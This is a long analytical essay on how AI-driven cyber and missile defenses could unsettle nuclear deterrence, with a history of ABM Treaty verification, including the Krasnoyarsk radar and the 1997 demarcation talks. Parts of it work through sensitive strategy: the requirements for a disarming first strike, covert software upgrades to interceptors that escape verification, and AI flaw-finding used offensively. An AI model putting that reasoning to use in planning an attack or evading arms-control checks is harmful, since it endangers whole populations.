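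Cyber deterrence means dissuading network attacks by threatening retaliation or by making attacks fail. For years the American military relied mostly on the threat of retaliation and tried to keep powerful tools in reserve. In 2018 U.S. Cyber Command switched to an approach called persistent engagement. Its hackers would operate constantly in foreign networks to disrupt attacks early and force rivals to spend their effort on defense. Supporters hoped the repeated contact would also work as silent bargaining, in which each side learned what the other would tolerate.

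States also break into networks they have no immediate plan to damage. In February 2024 American agencies warned that a Chinese state group, Volt Typhoon, had entered the networks of energy, water, transport and communications companies in the United States, and had stayed inside some of them for at least five years. The agencies believed the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis. China denied the accusation. Once inside, the group used genuine accounts and ordinary administrative tools, so patching the flaw it had entered through would not have been enough to remove it.

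On a hopeful view, such intrusions restrain both sides, because each knows the other could switch off part of its economy. Cyber conflict has been restrained so far. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis accept in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) that no state had answered another's cyberattack with conventional force. Cyberattacks had even helped to avoid violence. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes that might have killed 150 people and approved an attack on Iranian computers instead. Iran did not respond with force.

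But Trump chose a cyberattack because it would kill nobody, not because he feared Iranian hackers. Healey and Jervis suspect that the major powers' avoidance of armed conflict of every kind at the time also played a large part in the calm. Immunity to hacking would remove a country's fear of being hacked in return, but not these other reasons for restraint.

### When one side closes its networks

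Suppose Country A and Country B can each black out the other's cities. If A then secures its networks and keeps its ability to attack, it can threaten B with a blackout without facing the same threat in return.

Powell's formula for resolve, the largest risk a state will accept to win a dispute, gives a rough idea of how much bolder A would become. In the earlier example, a nuclear attack meant a loss of 95, and a shield that was 90 percent effective raised resolve from 10 percent to 69 percent. Suppose the worst B can do through A's networks is a loss of only 8. In the same dispute, A would accept a 77 percent risk of that loss even without protection. B's hackers weren't restraining A much, so A gains little from being immune to them.

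In a smaller dispute, where winning is worth 1 and giving in means losing 1 (instead of 5 each), A's resolve without protection is 22 percent. With immunity, A would never have a reason to give in if B could respond only by hacking. By this estimate, network immunity gives a country more freedom to act mainly in minor disputes, such as those over trade or spying. B could also respond in other ways. If it has nuclear weapons, it can still deter A from threatening anything vital, unless A can also stop those weapons.

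The transition to immunity may be more dangerous than immunity itself. B can use its access to A's networks only while that access lasts. James Miller, a former senior Pentagon official quoted by Healey and Jervis, thought a state might strike early in a conflict because it feared its rival was about to fix its own weaknesses. As in the bulletproof coat example, B can see A's protection being made and may attack before it is finished.

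Healey and Jervis call this reversal in a crisis the "escalation inversion". In quiet times a cyberattack is a mild alternative to force, but when war looks likely, each side is tempted to use its hidden access before the other finds it. They compare this pressure to the mobilization timetables of 1914. Maschmeyer foresees a similar pressure on a smaller scale. If AI defenders learn to recognize an attacker's methods after a few operations, the attacker may commit all its resources to one massive attack before they do.

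B probably wouldn't attack in peacetime because A was patching its computers. An attack would reveal B's access, invite reprisals and gain little, since A could repair most of the damage. The risk is greatest if a crisis breaks out while B is losing access to A's networks.

Once A's networks are secure, B has less to gain from attacking them first, and A has less reason to fear such an attack. Healey and Jervis want the United States, the European Union and China to make the internet safer together for roughly this reason. They think many of the pressures toward escalation would weaken if defenders had the advantage. But their proposal is meant to help everyone. If only A is secure and it can still attack B, then B keeps all its old reasons to act quickly in a crisis.

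### Weapons that a patch can destroy

Cold War planners could count missiles in satellite photographs and estimate what each would destroy. In 2015 Geist pointed out that planners cannot count or assess cyber weapons in a similar way. A new one can appear overnight, and a routine patch can make an old one useless just as fast. To predict the effects of an attack, a planner has to know how thousands of machines depend on one another, and most of that information is hidden or soon out of date.

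He concluded that no government could ever count on a cyber version of assured destruction. If he was right, A's immunity would upset a balance that was never very solid, because B could not have relied on its hackers to retaliate the way it relies on its submarines.

B also can't show A its cyber weapons without weakening them. Parading a missile doesn't make it less dangerous, but if B proved it could get into A's power grid, A would fix the vulnerability. In 2012, some American writers proposed that the United States consider a public cyber demonstration, like an above-ground nuclear test. Such a test might frighten a rival in general, but it would also use up the weapon. Threats of cyber retaliation therefore depend heavily on reputation.

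The same secrecy makes it hard for A to be sure that it is immune. A can't rule out that B has hidden a device in a chip or placed an agent in a control room, so a cautious president of A would hesitate to rely on immunity. B may notice only that it is losing access to A's networks, and assume that A can no longer be hacked. An untested missile shield would create the same doubts on both sides. But being wrong about hackers would be far less dangerous for A than being wrong about missiles, so its president might be more willing to take the risk.

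Cyberattacks have so far done limited damage. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, which used leaked American hacking tools, closed hospitals and disrupted shipping. Krishnan puts their global cost at $10 billion. Russia has twice cut off electricity to parts of Ukraine by hacking. In 2012 a panel of Pentagon advisers warned of an "existential" attack that could make a government lose control of its country. In 2015 the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, considered a catastrophic attack unlikely and expected a steady series of smaller ones. The historian Lawrence Freedman has asked what an attacker would do after the first attack, since hackers can't occupy territory and the victim could still send its army.

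AI might make such attacks worse by letting one side strike thousands of systems at once. Immunity to them would then be more valuable, and more like a nuclear shield than it would be today.

### Fixing a rival's computers by accident

Unlike a missile interceptor over Washington, which does nothing to protect Beijing, a software patch protects everyone who installs it. The updates that fix the flaws Mythos found in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and the Linux kernel, for example, are also available to America's rivals. The more a country secures itself by publicly fixing shared software, the fewer flaws its own hackers can exploit in other countries' networks.

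A could try to keep some flaws secret. Suppose it knows of 100 flaws in an operating system that both countries use, publishes patches for 90 and saves 10 for attacks. Those 10 remain in its own computers too, unless it gives its power companies and hospitals a secret, safer version. Thousands of organizations would have to install that version without a copy reaching B. If B got a copy, its engineers could compare it with the public version and see what A had fixed.

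One-sided immunity is more likely if the two countries use different software or one has better AI. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead. But in June it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, which would leave little time to exploit a monopoly.

One danger is greater with software than with nuclear weapons. A missile shield and the missiles it protects are different equipment, so B can see how much A has of each. But the same AI model that finds flaws in A's networks can find them in B's. Krishnan notes that Anthropic could not release the defensive skill without the offensive one. If A had the best such model, it could secure its own networks and break into B's in the same month, and B could not tell the two kinds of work apart until it was under attack.

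### Protecting the order to fire

Securing military command networks, unlike securing power grids, protects a country's ability to retaliate, so it is stabilizing by the usual test of what a defense protects.

Healey and Jervis thought the most dangerous temptation in cyber conflict was the belief that a state could blind or disarm its rival by hacking. They endorsed a proposal for a "thin line" of American strategic forces that could keep working through a cyberattack. Miller told them such a force might matter as much as dispersing bombers and building missile submarines had in the early Cold War. Like a defense of missile silos, the thin line wouldn't have to be perfect, since a few reliable links would spoil an attacker's plan.

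Proofs are well suited to securing a command link because it can run on a small amount of special-purpose code. Its owner can also keep it off the public internet and replace old equipment without asking thousands of private companies. The link would still need honest operators and trustworthy chips.

The United States is unlikely to send engineers to secure China's launch orders, although it would be safer if Chinese leaders did not fear that hackers could interfere with those orders in a crisis. It may still help China secure them through open-source software such as the seL4 kernel. Chinese leaders don't have to trust the people who wrote the kernel's proof, because Chinese engineers can run the proof checker themselves.

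## Could permitted defensive AI make one state dominant?

A tool-only proposal would ban or delay general, autonomous AI but permit narrow systems that people direct. Its supporters mostly fear that people will lose control of AI, so they judge a system by how hard it is to control. A missile tracker would easily pass that test, no matter how much it alarmed a rival state.

### What the plans allow

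*Keep the Future Human* is a detailed plan of this kind by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI risk. Aguirre thinks the worst dangers come from systems that are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence all at once, and he would regulate a system more strictly the more of these properties it has. Applied to defensive AI, his definitions would probably give these results:

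| Defensive system | Strong in | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Software that picks out warheads and reports to people | Intelligence | None on training; perhaps a safety case before use |
| Software that also fires the interceptors itself | Intelligence, autonomy | Registration; a safety case and independent audits before use |
| A general model that finds and fixes software flaws on its own | All three | Government approval before training; much stricter tests before use |

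A safety case is a developer's documented argument that a system is safe enough. Authorities in the country using the system would approve its safety case, so the American government would judge the one for an American missile shield. It would check whether the software might misfire or be hacked, but it would be unlikely to reject the software for being too effective against Chinese missiles.

Aguirre encourages defensive tools. He argues that turning away from general AI "does not mean compromising on national security", and he proposes "a nation-scale effort to create software that is verifiably secure". He also thinks some especially risky uses should face more scrutiny even if the system is narrow. His example is an expert virology system, but a government could treat missile defense the same way.

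Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a stricter plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitors those above 10²². The agreement would exempt "safe, application-specific AI activities", such as self-driving cars.

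A narrow system can perform very well and still fall far below those limits. Aguirre notes that training AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as much computing as training GPT-4. By common estimates for GPT-4, that is around 2 × 10²⁰ operations, a fiftieth of the amount at which monitoring would begin. If a warhead classifier needed no more than that, a country could train one without asking permission.

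Scher and his colleagues list AI capabilities that "undermine strategic deterrence and incentivize first strikes" among the risks of increasingly capable tools, though they think humanity could probably survive these risks. They are more worried about AI that permanently takes power from people.

Plan A, published in July 2026 by the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, pays more attention to the balance between countries. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists spreading power across more companies and countries among the plan's aims. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the United States and China would raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate and confine AI-driven economic growth to zones that both could monitor. Without these limits, if the two economies started out equal and the American economy grew by 150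 percent a year while China's grew by 100 percent, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years, and the United States could crush its rival. Plan A would eventually allow general AI as capable as the best human experts, under heavy guard, so it is not a tool-only proposal.

### Five steps to dominance

A state that obeyed a tool-only agreement might still come to dominate the others as follows:

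1. The agreement permits narrow defensive tools.
2. One state uses them to make its defenses nearly perfect.
3. Its rivals' threat of nuclear retaliation loses its force.
4. The state can then use its ordinary weapons to coerce them.
5. It dominates them, and inspectors never find a forbidden system, because it never built one.

The agreement would very likely permit the software that runs a shield, but it might not permit the AI needed to make a shield affordable. The cheap interceptors that Pimpale expects depend on AI doing most of the engineering and management. He imagines digital coworkers that work around the clock, much faster than people, and share everything they know. They would be general, autonomous and expert, which is the combination Aguirre most wants to restrict. Under the MIRI plan, companies could keep using today's models but could not train much better ones.

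A tool-only agreement would therefore probably make a near-perfect shield slower and more expensive to build. But Aguirre also argues that scientists with good narrow tools could achieve almost everything people hope to get from general AI. If he is right about medicine and physics, weapons engineers could probably do very well with narrow tools too.

### Defensive equipment that can attack

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on AI governance says that a pause agreement would have to specify clearly which activities it permits. "Defensive" would be a poor label for permitted activities, because some defensive equipment is also useful for attack.

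In February 2008, for example, an American warship used an SM-3 interceptor to destroy a failed American spy satellite about 250 kilometers up. Engineers had modified the software for the job. A satellite is an easier target than a warhead in some ways, because it follows a predictable path and carries no decoys.

Interceptors based in orbit could reach much higher. Early-warning satellites often orbit at about 36,000 kilometers. Climbing there from a low orbit takes a change in speed of about 2.4 kilometers per second, and the interceptor in the American Physical Society's design can change its speed by 4 kilometers per second just to fly out from its satellite. The climb would take about five hours, so the interceptor would need longer-lasting batteries and a different way of finding its target. The interceptor could reach radar and communications satellites in low orbits much sooner. A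 constellation built to stop missiles could therefore also help blind a rival before a first strike.

AI that finds software flaws can likewise be used for both defense and attack. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to hack a nuclear warning system outright. But he thinks flaws found by a model like Mythos could help an attacker confuse or delay the system, or make its operators doubt what it shows. If the attacker's missiles arrive in ten minutes, a few minutes of doubt might be enough to stop the defender from responding before they land.

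### A breakout that satellites can't photograph

Rivals would see some preparations but might miss others. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy said that other states could see and respond to large missile defenses and oceans full of sensors, because these would change the physical world. They might not notice if the United States suddenly became much better at analyzing intelligence it already collects. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, that an advance made inside a small data center may be "essentially impossible for an adversary to see from outside".

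The most likely hidden breakout for a missile shield is a software upgrade to interceptors already in place. Suppose a state has 200 interceptors, each with a 70 percent chance of hitting its target. The state strikes first, and its rival fires back with 20 warheads, each accompanied by nine decoys. If the shield's software can't tell warheads from decoys, it sends one interceptor at each of the 200 objects, and six warheads land on average.

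An upgrade that rules out half the decoys leaves 110 objects to shoot at, and two or three warheads land. If the software rules out nine decoys in ten, 38 objects are left. Each gets at least five interceptors, and the chance that any warhead lands is about one in 25, assuming the interceptors miss independently.

Satellite photographs would not show the upgrade, and it would not violate a tool-only agreement. It would still fail if the sensors could not detect any difference between decoys and warheads.

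States already use interceptors beyond their original purpose. In November 2020, the U.S. Navy destroyed a mock ICBM with a version of the SM-3 designed to intercept shorter-range missiles. This was a single planned test, but the Navy has bought hundreds of SM-3s of various types. A Russian or Chinese planner who counts only the 44 interceptors in Alaska and California may underestimate how many the United States could use against ICBMs.

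Hidden progress can be dangerous even if it doesn't lead to dominance. Pruet and colleagues reason that a lagging state has little reason to attack the leader if AI's benefits arrive gradually, because it would lose more by attacking than by waiting, but has a stronger reason to strike early if one advance could suddenly give the leader a decisive advantage. A rival that knows software can improve overnight may fear a sudden advance even when the leader's hidden progress is slow.

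### How much offense a shield needs

Country A's shield could stop most of a ragged retaliation but little of a full attack. Offense and defense combine by multiplication:

warheads that land = arsenal × (1 − share destroyed before launch) × (1 − share stopped in flight).

This table shows what chance a shield needs of stopping each of a rival's 1,000 warheads to have a 90 percent chance of stopping them all, assuming the chance is the same for each warhead and independent of the others.

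| Share destroyed before launch | Warheads left | Share the shield must be able to stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 99.99% |
| 90% | 100 | 99.9% |
| 99% | 10 | 99% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 90% |

Without a first strike, the shield must stop all but about one warhead in 10,000. Nobody has a plausible design for such a shield, so in practice the third step, in which retaliation loses its force, requires counterforce weapons as well. A tool-only agreement would not remove those weapons, since the nuclear powers built them without AI.

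Coercion also requires something to threaten with. If Switzerland had a perfect missile shield, it would be safe, but it still couldn't force Russia to do anything. The United States already has the missiles, submarines and conventional forces to back up its demands.

### Six requirements for a disarming strike

Pimpale lists six things an attacker would have to achieve, and missile defense is only one of them.

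| Requirement | How AI might help meet it | Would it look defensive? |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent launch on warning | Design missiles that arrive sooner; find flaws in warning systems | The search for flaws might |
| Find and destroy submarines | Make radar satellites, laser satellites and underwater drones cheaper | The sensors might |
| Find and destroy missile trucks | Search images from the same satellites | The sensors might |
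| Destroy the silos | Make missiles more accurate | No |
| Stop the missiles that survive | Make interceptors cheap enough to put tens of thousands in orbit | Yes |
| Overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons | Make missiles accurate enough for small warheads | No |

An attacker could pursue much of this list and call it defensive, although the missiles would be harder to justify that way. Pimpale suggests that a state planning a surprise attack might even disguise orbiting nuclear weapons as a constellation of data centers.

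Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible version. Russia and China normally keep their missile trucks in garrisons, so the attacker would know where everything was except a handful of submarines. A missile fired on a low path from a submarine could travel 2,000 kilometers in ten minutes, while the victim's leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a reply. Very accurate missiles could use small warheads with little or no fallout, which he thinks might cut the deaths from millions to tens of thousands. He estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to develop this capability.

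The rival's submarines are probably the hardest targets. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine. Lasers might find a stationary one within 200 meters of the surface, but only in clear weather. To follow submarines continuously, the attacker would also need underwater drones, which still have trouble operating on their own. Winter-Levy thinks this would take an enormous number of drones, some in waters where the rival could sabotage them.

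AI might speed up the search for better ways to find submarines. In an illustration from Pruet and colleagues, AI makes undersea sensing research ten times faster by 2030, so the following decade brings a century of progress. By 2040, detection methods would be far beyond what the designers of America's new Columbia-class submarines planned for, before the last of the 12 boats had made its first deployment.

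In the 1980s the United States came closer to meeting several of these requirements than people often realize. Its navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because they had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Pimpale also cites a secret 1983 government study that found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might let the United States destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. Even so, the United States could not dictate Soviet policy. It had no working shield, and Winter-Levy says its submarine tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike.

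### A plan that nobody can test

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think an attacker would need to be nearly certain of success. If Pimpale's five technical requirements are independent and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of meeting each, it has only a 77 percent chance of meeting all five. To have a 99 percent chance of meeting all five, it would need a 99.8 percent chance of meeting each.

That calculation is somewhat unfair to Pimpale, because a good shield can make up for a missed truck or submarine, which is why he says missile defense makes the whole scheme viable. But the attacker then relies most on the shield when the rest of the plan has gone wrong.

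The attacker also can't rehearse sinking every Russian submarine at once, and testing malware on a real nuclear command network might look like the start of a war. The attacker could build a model of the network, but the model's accuracy would depend on what spies could learn about a very secret system. Even a successful attack on the command network might not prevent retaliation. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate automatically if the leadership appeared to have been destroyed.

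Pimpale and Winter-Levy disagree most about how well a rival could adapt. Pimpale expects the leader to adapt faster because it has better AI, and to defeat each new countermeasure the rival tries. Winter-Levy thinks the weaker side has the easier task because it can hang netting over roads, drive its launchers faster and play recordings of submarines underwater, none of which requires advanced AI.

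Winter-Levy's argument is stronger if the rival has years to respond. He concedes that if AI improved from below human level to far above it within weeks or months, there could be a dangerous period before other states adapted. Tool-only proposals are meant to prevent such rapid improvement. An agreement that permits defensive AI might therefore still block one of the more likely ways for a state to become dominant.

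### Secret advantages are hard to use as threats

A state that secretly had a near-perfect shield and the means for a disarming strike could not use them to coerce anyone until it revealed them. Pimpale describes the choice it would face. If it keeps its preparations secret, its rivals won't develop countermeasures, but it can benefit only by fighting a nuclear war. If it shows what it can do, its rivals may give in without a fight, but they can also start looking for ways to counter it.

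This problem is especially serious for the software breakout. To convince Russia that a new classifier works, the United States would have to show it identifying realistic decoys, and Russian engineers would learn which decoys to redesign. Without proof, Russia might assume the United States was bluffing. A U.S. leader who secretly trusted the software could still take more risks in a crisis, as in Powell's model, so the upgrade could make war more likely without winning any concessions.

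### What could the leading state demand?

If the state solves all these problems and its rivals know they can no longer hit its cities, they could still use nuclear weapons against its troops, ships and overseas bases, or against allies outside the shield. An army invading Russia would be in great danger even if New York were safe. A desperate state could also build a bomb that spreads extra radioactive fallout and explode it at home. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls such a weapon a "salted bomb". Interceptors could not stop the explosion, though the state would poison itself first.

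Military superiority also often fails to produce political control. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength but have little ability to make it do what they want. North Korea has nuclear weapons, so that case doesn't show what would happen if those weapons stopped working. Vietnam and the Taliban had no nuclear weapons, and each outlasted a technologically far superior United States. From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only nuclear power, but it did not use its monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from getting a bomb.

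These examples count against the idea that a dominant state could govern the world as it liked, but less against narrower coercion. A state with no wish to occupy its rival might still demand that the rival give up an island or stop building missiles, and such demands could be hard to refuse if the rival's nuclear threats no longer worked.

The LessWrong essay describes how a state could become dominant gradually, without a first strike. The leading state builds overwhelming conventional forces and makes a series of demands, each too small to justify a nuclear war. To push for Taiwan's independence, for example, the United States might build up its forces and use propaganda to persuade China's elite that they could not win a war over the island. Nobody knows in advance which demand will provoke a nuclear war, because the rival's leaders may react out of pride or fear for their own survival.

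### Buying time

According to the essay, a nuclear deterrent only gives a lagging state time to make its forces harder to destroy. If the United States had suddenly acquired modern ICBMs in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike first. But missiles improved slowly enough for the Soviet Union to adapt. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are more optimistic about how long deterrence will last, but agree that the outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than states can respond.

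The essay expects a deterrent to help different countries to very different degrees:

- China could probably preserve its deterrent, because it has its own AI industry and could use the time to improve its forces.
- Russia has many more warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI, so the United States and China might eventually outgrow it.
- Smaller nuclear powers would be the easiest to dominate, since a shield has fewer warheads to stop and most of them depend more on trade with stronger states.

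This ranking is only one writer's judgment, but it fits how missile defense works, since a small shield matters most against a country with few warheads. Permitted defensive AI is therefore much more likely to let a great power dominate small nuclear states than dominate another great power. Russia's position would depend partly on China, which could sell it computing power and advanced models.

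## Could limits or sharing make strong defenses safe?

A state that fears a rival's defenses could seek an agreement to limit them, or it could accept them in return for similar defenses of its own. The superpowers accepted limits on their defenses for thirty years. They also discussed sharing defenses but never did so.

### What counted as a missile defense

The ABM Treaty's limit of a hundred interceptors per site would have had little effect if either country could have built more and called them something else. Both had air defenses and early-warning radars that might have helped to stop missiles. So the negotiators defined an ABM system by its purpose, as any system "to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory". The treaty lists interceptors, launchers and radars only as the parts in use at the time.

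The two countries also promised not to give other equipment the ability to counter strategic missiles, and not to test it "in an ABM mode". Outsiders can't easily tell what a missile can do, but they can watch a test. *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), a set of notes to the treaty, includes the American explanation of the phrase. Testing an air-defense missile would break the ban if, for example, the target followed a path like a strategic missile's, or the air-defense missile climbed higher than it needed to hit aircraft.

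In 1972, John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told the Senate that a target would count as strategic if it flew faster than 2 kilometers per second or higher than 40 kilometers. Greenburg (1995), in *Theater Ballistic Missile Defense*, explains that the altitude threshold gave the United States grounds to challenge Soviet air-defense missiles, while the speed threshold set a boundary for the American missile that became Patriot. The Soviet Union never agreed to either number.

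The negotiators gave large radars special attention because they took the longest to build. Phased-array radars steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once. The negotiators set a limit of three million on such a radar's average power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square meters. A 50-kilowatt radar with a 60-square-meter antenna would reach the limit. Radars above it were legal only for certain purposes, such as early warning or tracking satellites. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outward, where they could detect an incoming attack but do little to guide interceptors over the interior.

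Other rules limited what each launcher and interceptor could do. The treaty banned launchers that could fire more than one interceptor at a time or reload quickly, and an agreed statement banned interceptors with multiple independently guided warheads.

### A radar in the wrong place

In mid-1983 American intelligence discovered a huge phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was about 740 kilometers from the nearest Soviet border and faced northeast across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking satellites, which would have made it legal. American officials replied that it looked just like the Soviet Union's other new early-warning radars and filled a gap in their coverage.

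The Americans were right about the violation, but the radar would have guided interceptors poorly. Its frequency was less than a tenth of that used by modern missile-defense radars, so it would have tracked warheads less accurately, and nuclear explosions could easily have blinded it. An American congressional team that visited in 1987 found that it had ordinary windows and depended on outside electricity. The Soviets had probably put it there to save money, since covering the same gap legally would have taken one or two radars in the remote far northeast.

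Gorbachev stopped construction that October. The following year, American negotiators went to a scheduled review of the treaty with instructions to get the radar dismantled, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*. The Soviets refused to dismantle it without conditions until September 1989. A month later their foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty.

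The siting rule worked in this case, though slowly. Satellites could photograph where the radar was and which way it faced, and the dispute ended after six years, before the radar operated. Arguing about the radar's purpose could not have settled the dispute, because the Soviets could always claim an innocent one.

### One treaty, two readings

The negotiators knew in 1972 that lasers or other inventions might replace interceptors. In Agreed Statement D, the two countries promised to discuss specific limits on any systems "based on other physical principles" that appeared. On the usual reading, neither country could deploy such a system until they had agreed on those limits, or develop or test one in space at all.

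In October 1985, Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced on a Sunday talk show that the treaty allowed the development and testing of these new systems, even in space. This "broad" reading would have freed much of the Strategic Defense Initiative from the treaty. It rested on a study that the State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, had finished in two and a half weeks.

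Holmes and Weinrod (1987), in *Weighing the Evidence*, argued for the broad reading of the ABM Treaty. They said the negotiators would not have needed a separate statement about new technologies if the rest of the treaty already covered lasers. They also noted that this statement, Statement D, refers only to deployment, while other provisions mention development and testing too. That is a fair argument from the text, but in 1972 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had told a senator, in a written answer to a question about lasers, that the treaty banned the development and testing of space-based systems. James Buckley, one of the two senators who voted against the treaty, opposed it for that reason. In 1987 Congress barred tests that went beyond the narrow reading, and the Clinton administration returned to that reading in 1993.

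AI would fit awkwardly into either reading. A better program for recognizing warheads is not a new physical principle, and the treaty expressly allowed both countries to modernize their permitted systems. A country could therefore have legally doubled the effectiveness of its hundred interceptors with new software. But if similar software had enabled its air-defense missiles to stop an ICBM, it would have broken the treaty, and nobody outside the country would have known without a test.

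### Drawing the line by speed

Iraq's missile attacks in the 1991 Gulf War made the United States want better defenses against shorter-range missiles. The treaty allowed these, but it didn't define which missiles counted as "strategic". The superpowers had counted one Soviet submarine missile as strategic in 1972, though its range was only 1,400 kilometers. By the 1990s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, China had a regional missile with a range of 3,500 kilometers.

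The United States proposed to count an interceptor as strategic only if it had destroyed a target moving faster than 5 kilometers per second in a test. (Modern ICBMs reach at least 7.) Russia objected that a system might be able to stop its missiles even if the United States had never tested it against them, and the same objection applies to software.

Russia also wanted to limit the interceptors' speed to 3 kilometers per second. Faster interceptors can protect more territory. In 200 seconds, one flying at 3 kilometers per second can travel 600 kilometers, while one flying at 4.5 can travel 900 and so reach more than twice the area. The United States refused because some of the Navy's planned interceptors would have exceeded the limit.

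The two countries signed a compromise in September 1997, together with Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan.

| | Interceptors up to 3 km per second | Faster interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest target allowed in tests | 5 km per second | 5 km per second |
| Longest-range target allowed in tests | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
| Does the system comply with the ABM Treaty? | Yes, if it stays within the test limits | Each country judges its own |
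| Interceptors in space | Treated as faster interceptors | Banned |
| Sensors in space | Allowed | Allowed |

They also agreed to tell each other about planned tests and to exchange data every year, including how many launchers each type of ship had, how many interceptors each type of aircraft could carry, and the highest speed an interceptor had reached in a test. The agreements never took effect. Clinton did not submit them to the Senate, and his successor abandoned the whole treaty.

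A speed limit on test targets can catch a system being adapted for a new role. The U.S. Navy's interception of a mock ICBM in November 2020 would have violated the 1997 rules if the target flew as fast as a real ICBM. But the rules would not have caught software improvements tested only in simulations.

### Counting what software can't multiply

Inspectors might try to examine the software. Its owner would have good reason to refuse, because anyone who knew how the program recognized warheads could design decoys to fool it. The owner could also install a different program the day after the inspection. A rival would be safer assuming the software is perfect and seeking limits on the equipment.

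If each interceptor can destroy only one warhead, 200 interceptors can stop at most 200, whatever program guides them. That gives a simple rule:

warheads that must survive a first strike = interceptors + warheads that must land to deter.

Suppose Russia has 1,500 deployed warheads and believes that 50 landing on American cities would deter any president. If the United States has 200 interceptors and each destroys one warhead, 250 Russian warheads, or one in six, must survive an American first strike. Russia can plan on that figure without knowing anything about American software.

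A small arsenal leaves much less room for defenses. In the earlier example, 20 of China's 200 warheads survived a first strike, and the 44 interceptors in Alaska and California could engage 11 of them by firing four at each. If the interceptors and software were perfect, one interceptor per warhead would be enough, and the same 44 could stop all 20 with 24 left over. If China had 600 such warheads, 60 would survive the same strike, and at least 16 would land. Whatever China's motives, its buildup may therefore make it easier to find a limit on defenses that China could accept and that still left the United States some defense against North Korea.

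Interceptors are not the only things that inspectors could count.

| What they could count | What it would reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors | The most warheads the shield could stop | Interceptors hidden or built for another purpose |
| Satellites | A shield in orbit, which needs hundreds or thousands | Interceptors inside ordinary-looking satellites |
| Sensors | New radars, or lasers for sorting decoys | Better use of data from existing sensors |
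| Tests | Practice against faster targets or realistic decoys | Software tested only in simulations |

The interceptor count is the most useful of these because better software doesn't make it obsolete. It would have to include the Navy's hundreds of SM-3s as well as the 44 interceptors in silos. The United States would dislike that because it uses SM-3s to protect ships and allies. Inspectors would probably need to look inside satellites before launch.

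Limits on testing make it harder for leaders to trust better software, though they don't stop anyone from writing it. A president is less likely to start a war that depends on a program no one has tried against realistic decoys. But the limits reassure the rival less than they restrain the president, because the rival still has to allow for the chance that the program works.

In the late 1980s, supporters of the ABM Treaty discussed two levels of restriction for uncertain technologies. The parties would have to give notice of a fairly modest laser or sensor and discuss it, and they would ban only much more capable ones. This could suit AI-guided defenses, because a government could disclose a new sensor without having to admit it was building a strategic shield.

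### Nitze's three tests

Some people who wanted strong defenses also thought that building them carelessly would be dangerous. Paul Nitze, who had warned about Soviet civil defense in the 1970s, was Reagan's senior arms control adviser by 1985. In a speech in Philadelphia that February, he set three conditions for deploying a missile shield:

- It had to be effective.
- It had to survive an attack on itself, since a fragile shield would be a tempting target for a first strike.
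- It had to be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding more defense had to cost less than the missiles or decoys that would cancel it.

Reagan adopted the conditions and Congress wrote them into law. The Defense Department tried to replace the cost condition with a vaguer requirement that the shield be "affordable". That would have been much easier to meet, because a rich country can afford a defense that costs ten times as much as the weapons needed to defeat it.

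Nitze imagined that the superpowers would make deep cuts in their offensive weapons for about ten years, then add non-nuclear defenses in stages, and perhaps eventually get rid of nuclear weapons. The plans for Reagan's program were quite different. Its first phase was supposed to stop 40 percent of an attack by 4,700 warheads, which would have let about 2,800 through.

A shield in orbit still fails the cost-exchange test against an intact arsenal, even at the low prices Pimpale expects from AI. Ground-based interceptors might pass if they cost $3 million each and could pick out warheads. Passing Nitze's tests would not make a shield safe, though. A rival that can't afford to overcome a shield may give up the arms race, as Nitze hoped, but it also loses its ability to retaliate. The more cost-effective the shield is, the more the rival needs some other assurance, such as a shield of its own.

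### Reagan's offer

Reagan answered that concern within a week of announcing his program in 1983, when he suggested that a future president could give the Soviet Union the same defense. Walter Mondale, his opponent in the 1984 election, objected to handing over America's most advanced technology, but Reagan kept making the offer. He often compared the shield to the gas masks that countries kept after banning poison gas.

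Gorbachev did not believe that Reagan would share the shield. At Reykjavik in 1986, he said he could not take the idea seriously when the United States would not even share oil equipment or machinery for dairies, and that sharing the shield would be "a second American revolution". Reagan seems to have been sincere, but Gorbachev's doubts were sensible because the shield did not exist, Reagan had a little over two years left in office, and a later president or Congress could have refused to share it.

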